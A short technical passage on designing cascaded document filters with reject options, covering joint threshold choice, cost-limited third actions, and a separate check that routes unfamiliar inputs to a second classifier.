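A filter with a second classifier has several thresholds, and changing one affects the best setting for the others. In *CascadeFilter*, He, Zhong and colleagues (2026) run a small model first on extracts, then on whole documents, and pass whatever is still uncertain to a large model. They choose both of the small model's thresholds together, picking the pair that uses the least compute while keeping errors below a set limit. Their guarantee covers only agreement with the large model, which can be wrong. The developer should also test the whole filter by training on its output, because Chen and colleagues' filter got worse when they added a more accurate second classifier.

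If the cost of a third action is hard to state, the developer can limit how many documents receive it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that such a limit leads to the same kind of rule as a stated cost. The developer finds the expected cost of the better of the two ordinary decisions for each document, then applies the third action to the documents where that cost is highest.

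These rules depend on accurate probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. These are likely to be largest for documents unlike anything in the scorer's training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes declining to classify a case because it is ambiguous from declining because it is unfamiliar, and most classifiers' scores reflect only ambiguity. A threat in a dialect the scorer has never seen may score 0.02 and never reach the second classifier. To catch it, the developer needs a separate check that sends unfamiliar documents to the second classifier whatever their score.
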